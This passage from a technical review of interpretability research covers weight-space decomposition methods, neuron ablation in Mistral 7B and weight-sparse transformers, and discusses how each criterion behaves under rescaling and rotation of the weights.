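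The ablation criterion is invariant to rescaling, rotation and the mixing matrices of attention. If one of these changes turns $W$ into $SWT^{-1}$, the pieces become $(SU_c)(V_c^{\top}T^{-1})$, and removing a piece has the same effect as before. The training procedure is not fully invariant, because its loss also includes the squared difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights, which depends on scale. Two copies of a network that differ only by rescaling could therefore get different decompositions.

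*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a successor method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method trains against ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible, as well as random ones. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and on average 205 of them mattered for a given token. In attention, the pieces typically spanned several heads, which suggests that single heads can be the wrong units too.

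The reconstruction is still rough. The original model's loss was 2.71. Randomly ablating unimportant pieces raised it to 2.84, a level the original had reached 27% of the way through training. Keeping only the important pieces gave a loss of 2.94 to 3.02, depending on the threshold. A longer search for damaging ablations broke the model. The KL divergence, which measures how far its predictions are from the original's, rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160. This steep rise leaves doubt about whether the discarded pieces are unused, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. They also built a method for grouping pieces into larger components but rarely needed it, so their results concern small mechanisms more than modules.

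Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) recover only the pieces that chosen inputs use and leave everything else in one large component. They extracted the part of a four-block model that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages, using about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition. In a 12-block model, they removed and rewired memorised sequences with negligible side effects. These edits are stronger evidence than a weight score that parts of the model do separate jobs, and the criterion has the same invariance as before.

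### Specialised neurons in ordinary transformers

In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) looked for specialised neurons in an image model and in Mistral 7B. They compared each neuron's average absolute activity on two sets of data, selected neurons by the ratio, and removed enough of them to lower accuracy on one kind of text by 20%. Removing the neurons selected for biology lowered accuracy on high-school biology questions to 85% of its original level and left accuracy on US history unchanged. Neuron rescaling does not change the effect of the ablation, and it changes the ratio only through a small constant in the denominator.

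They grouped neurons by running k-means on the raw input weights, and the distances between those weights depend on how the model splits scale between weights and gains. Folding the gains into the weights first would remove this dependence, and rotating the residual stream would then leave the distances unchanged. The clusters matched the task-specific neurons best in early and late layers. Randomly initialised models showed a similar pattern of overlap between the neurons selected for different subjects, so part of that pattern comes from the data and the architecture rather than from learning.

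### Transformers trained to have few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do the task with the rest fixed at their average values. They measured the size of this circuit by counting its nonzero weights. At equal pretraining loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model.

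The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Ablating the circuits' nodes severely damaged performance, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient. Gao and colleagues also used their account of how a model counts brackets to correctly predict inputs that would fool it. However, they chose the three circuits by hand for apparent simplicity and did not test whether different tasks use separate parts of the network.

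Rescaling the weights or folding in the gains doesn't change the number of non-zero weights. The models use RMSNorm, which avoids subtracting row averages, a step that would turn zeros into small weights. However, scale affects which weights survive training, because only the largest in each matrix are kept after each step. Rotations and the mixing matrices of attention also change the count, because they fill in zeros. The sparse models mostly rule these out by keeping only the largest quarter of the activations at many points, an operation that depends on the individual channels. An ordinary dense transformer has no such fixed axes, so part of the 16-fold difference could reflect an unfavourable choice of axes for the dense model.

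The same caution applies to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), which reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. Rescaling changes a weight's size but not which two units it connects. But rotating a dense model's residual stream replaces every weight that reads from it or writes to it, so single weights in a dense model may be hard to explain partly because the axes are arbitrary.

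Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, and they had not kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. To partly get around these limits, they trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.
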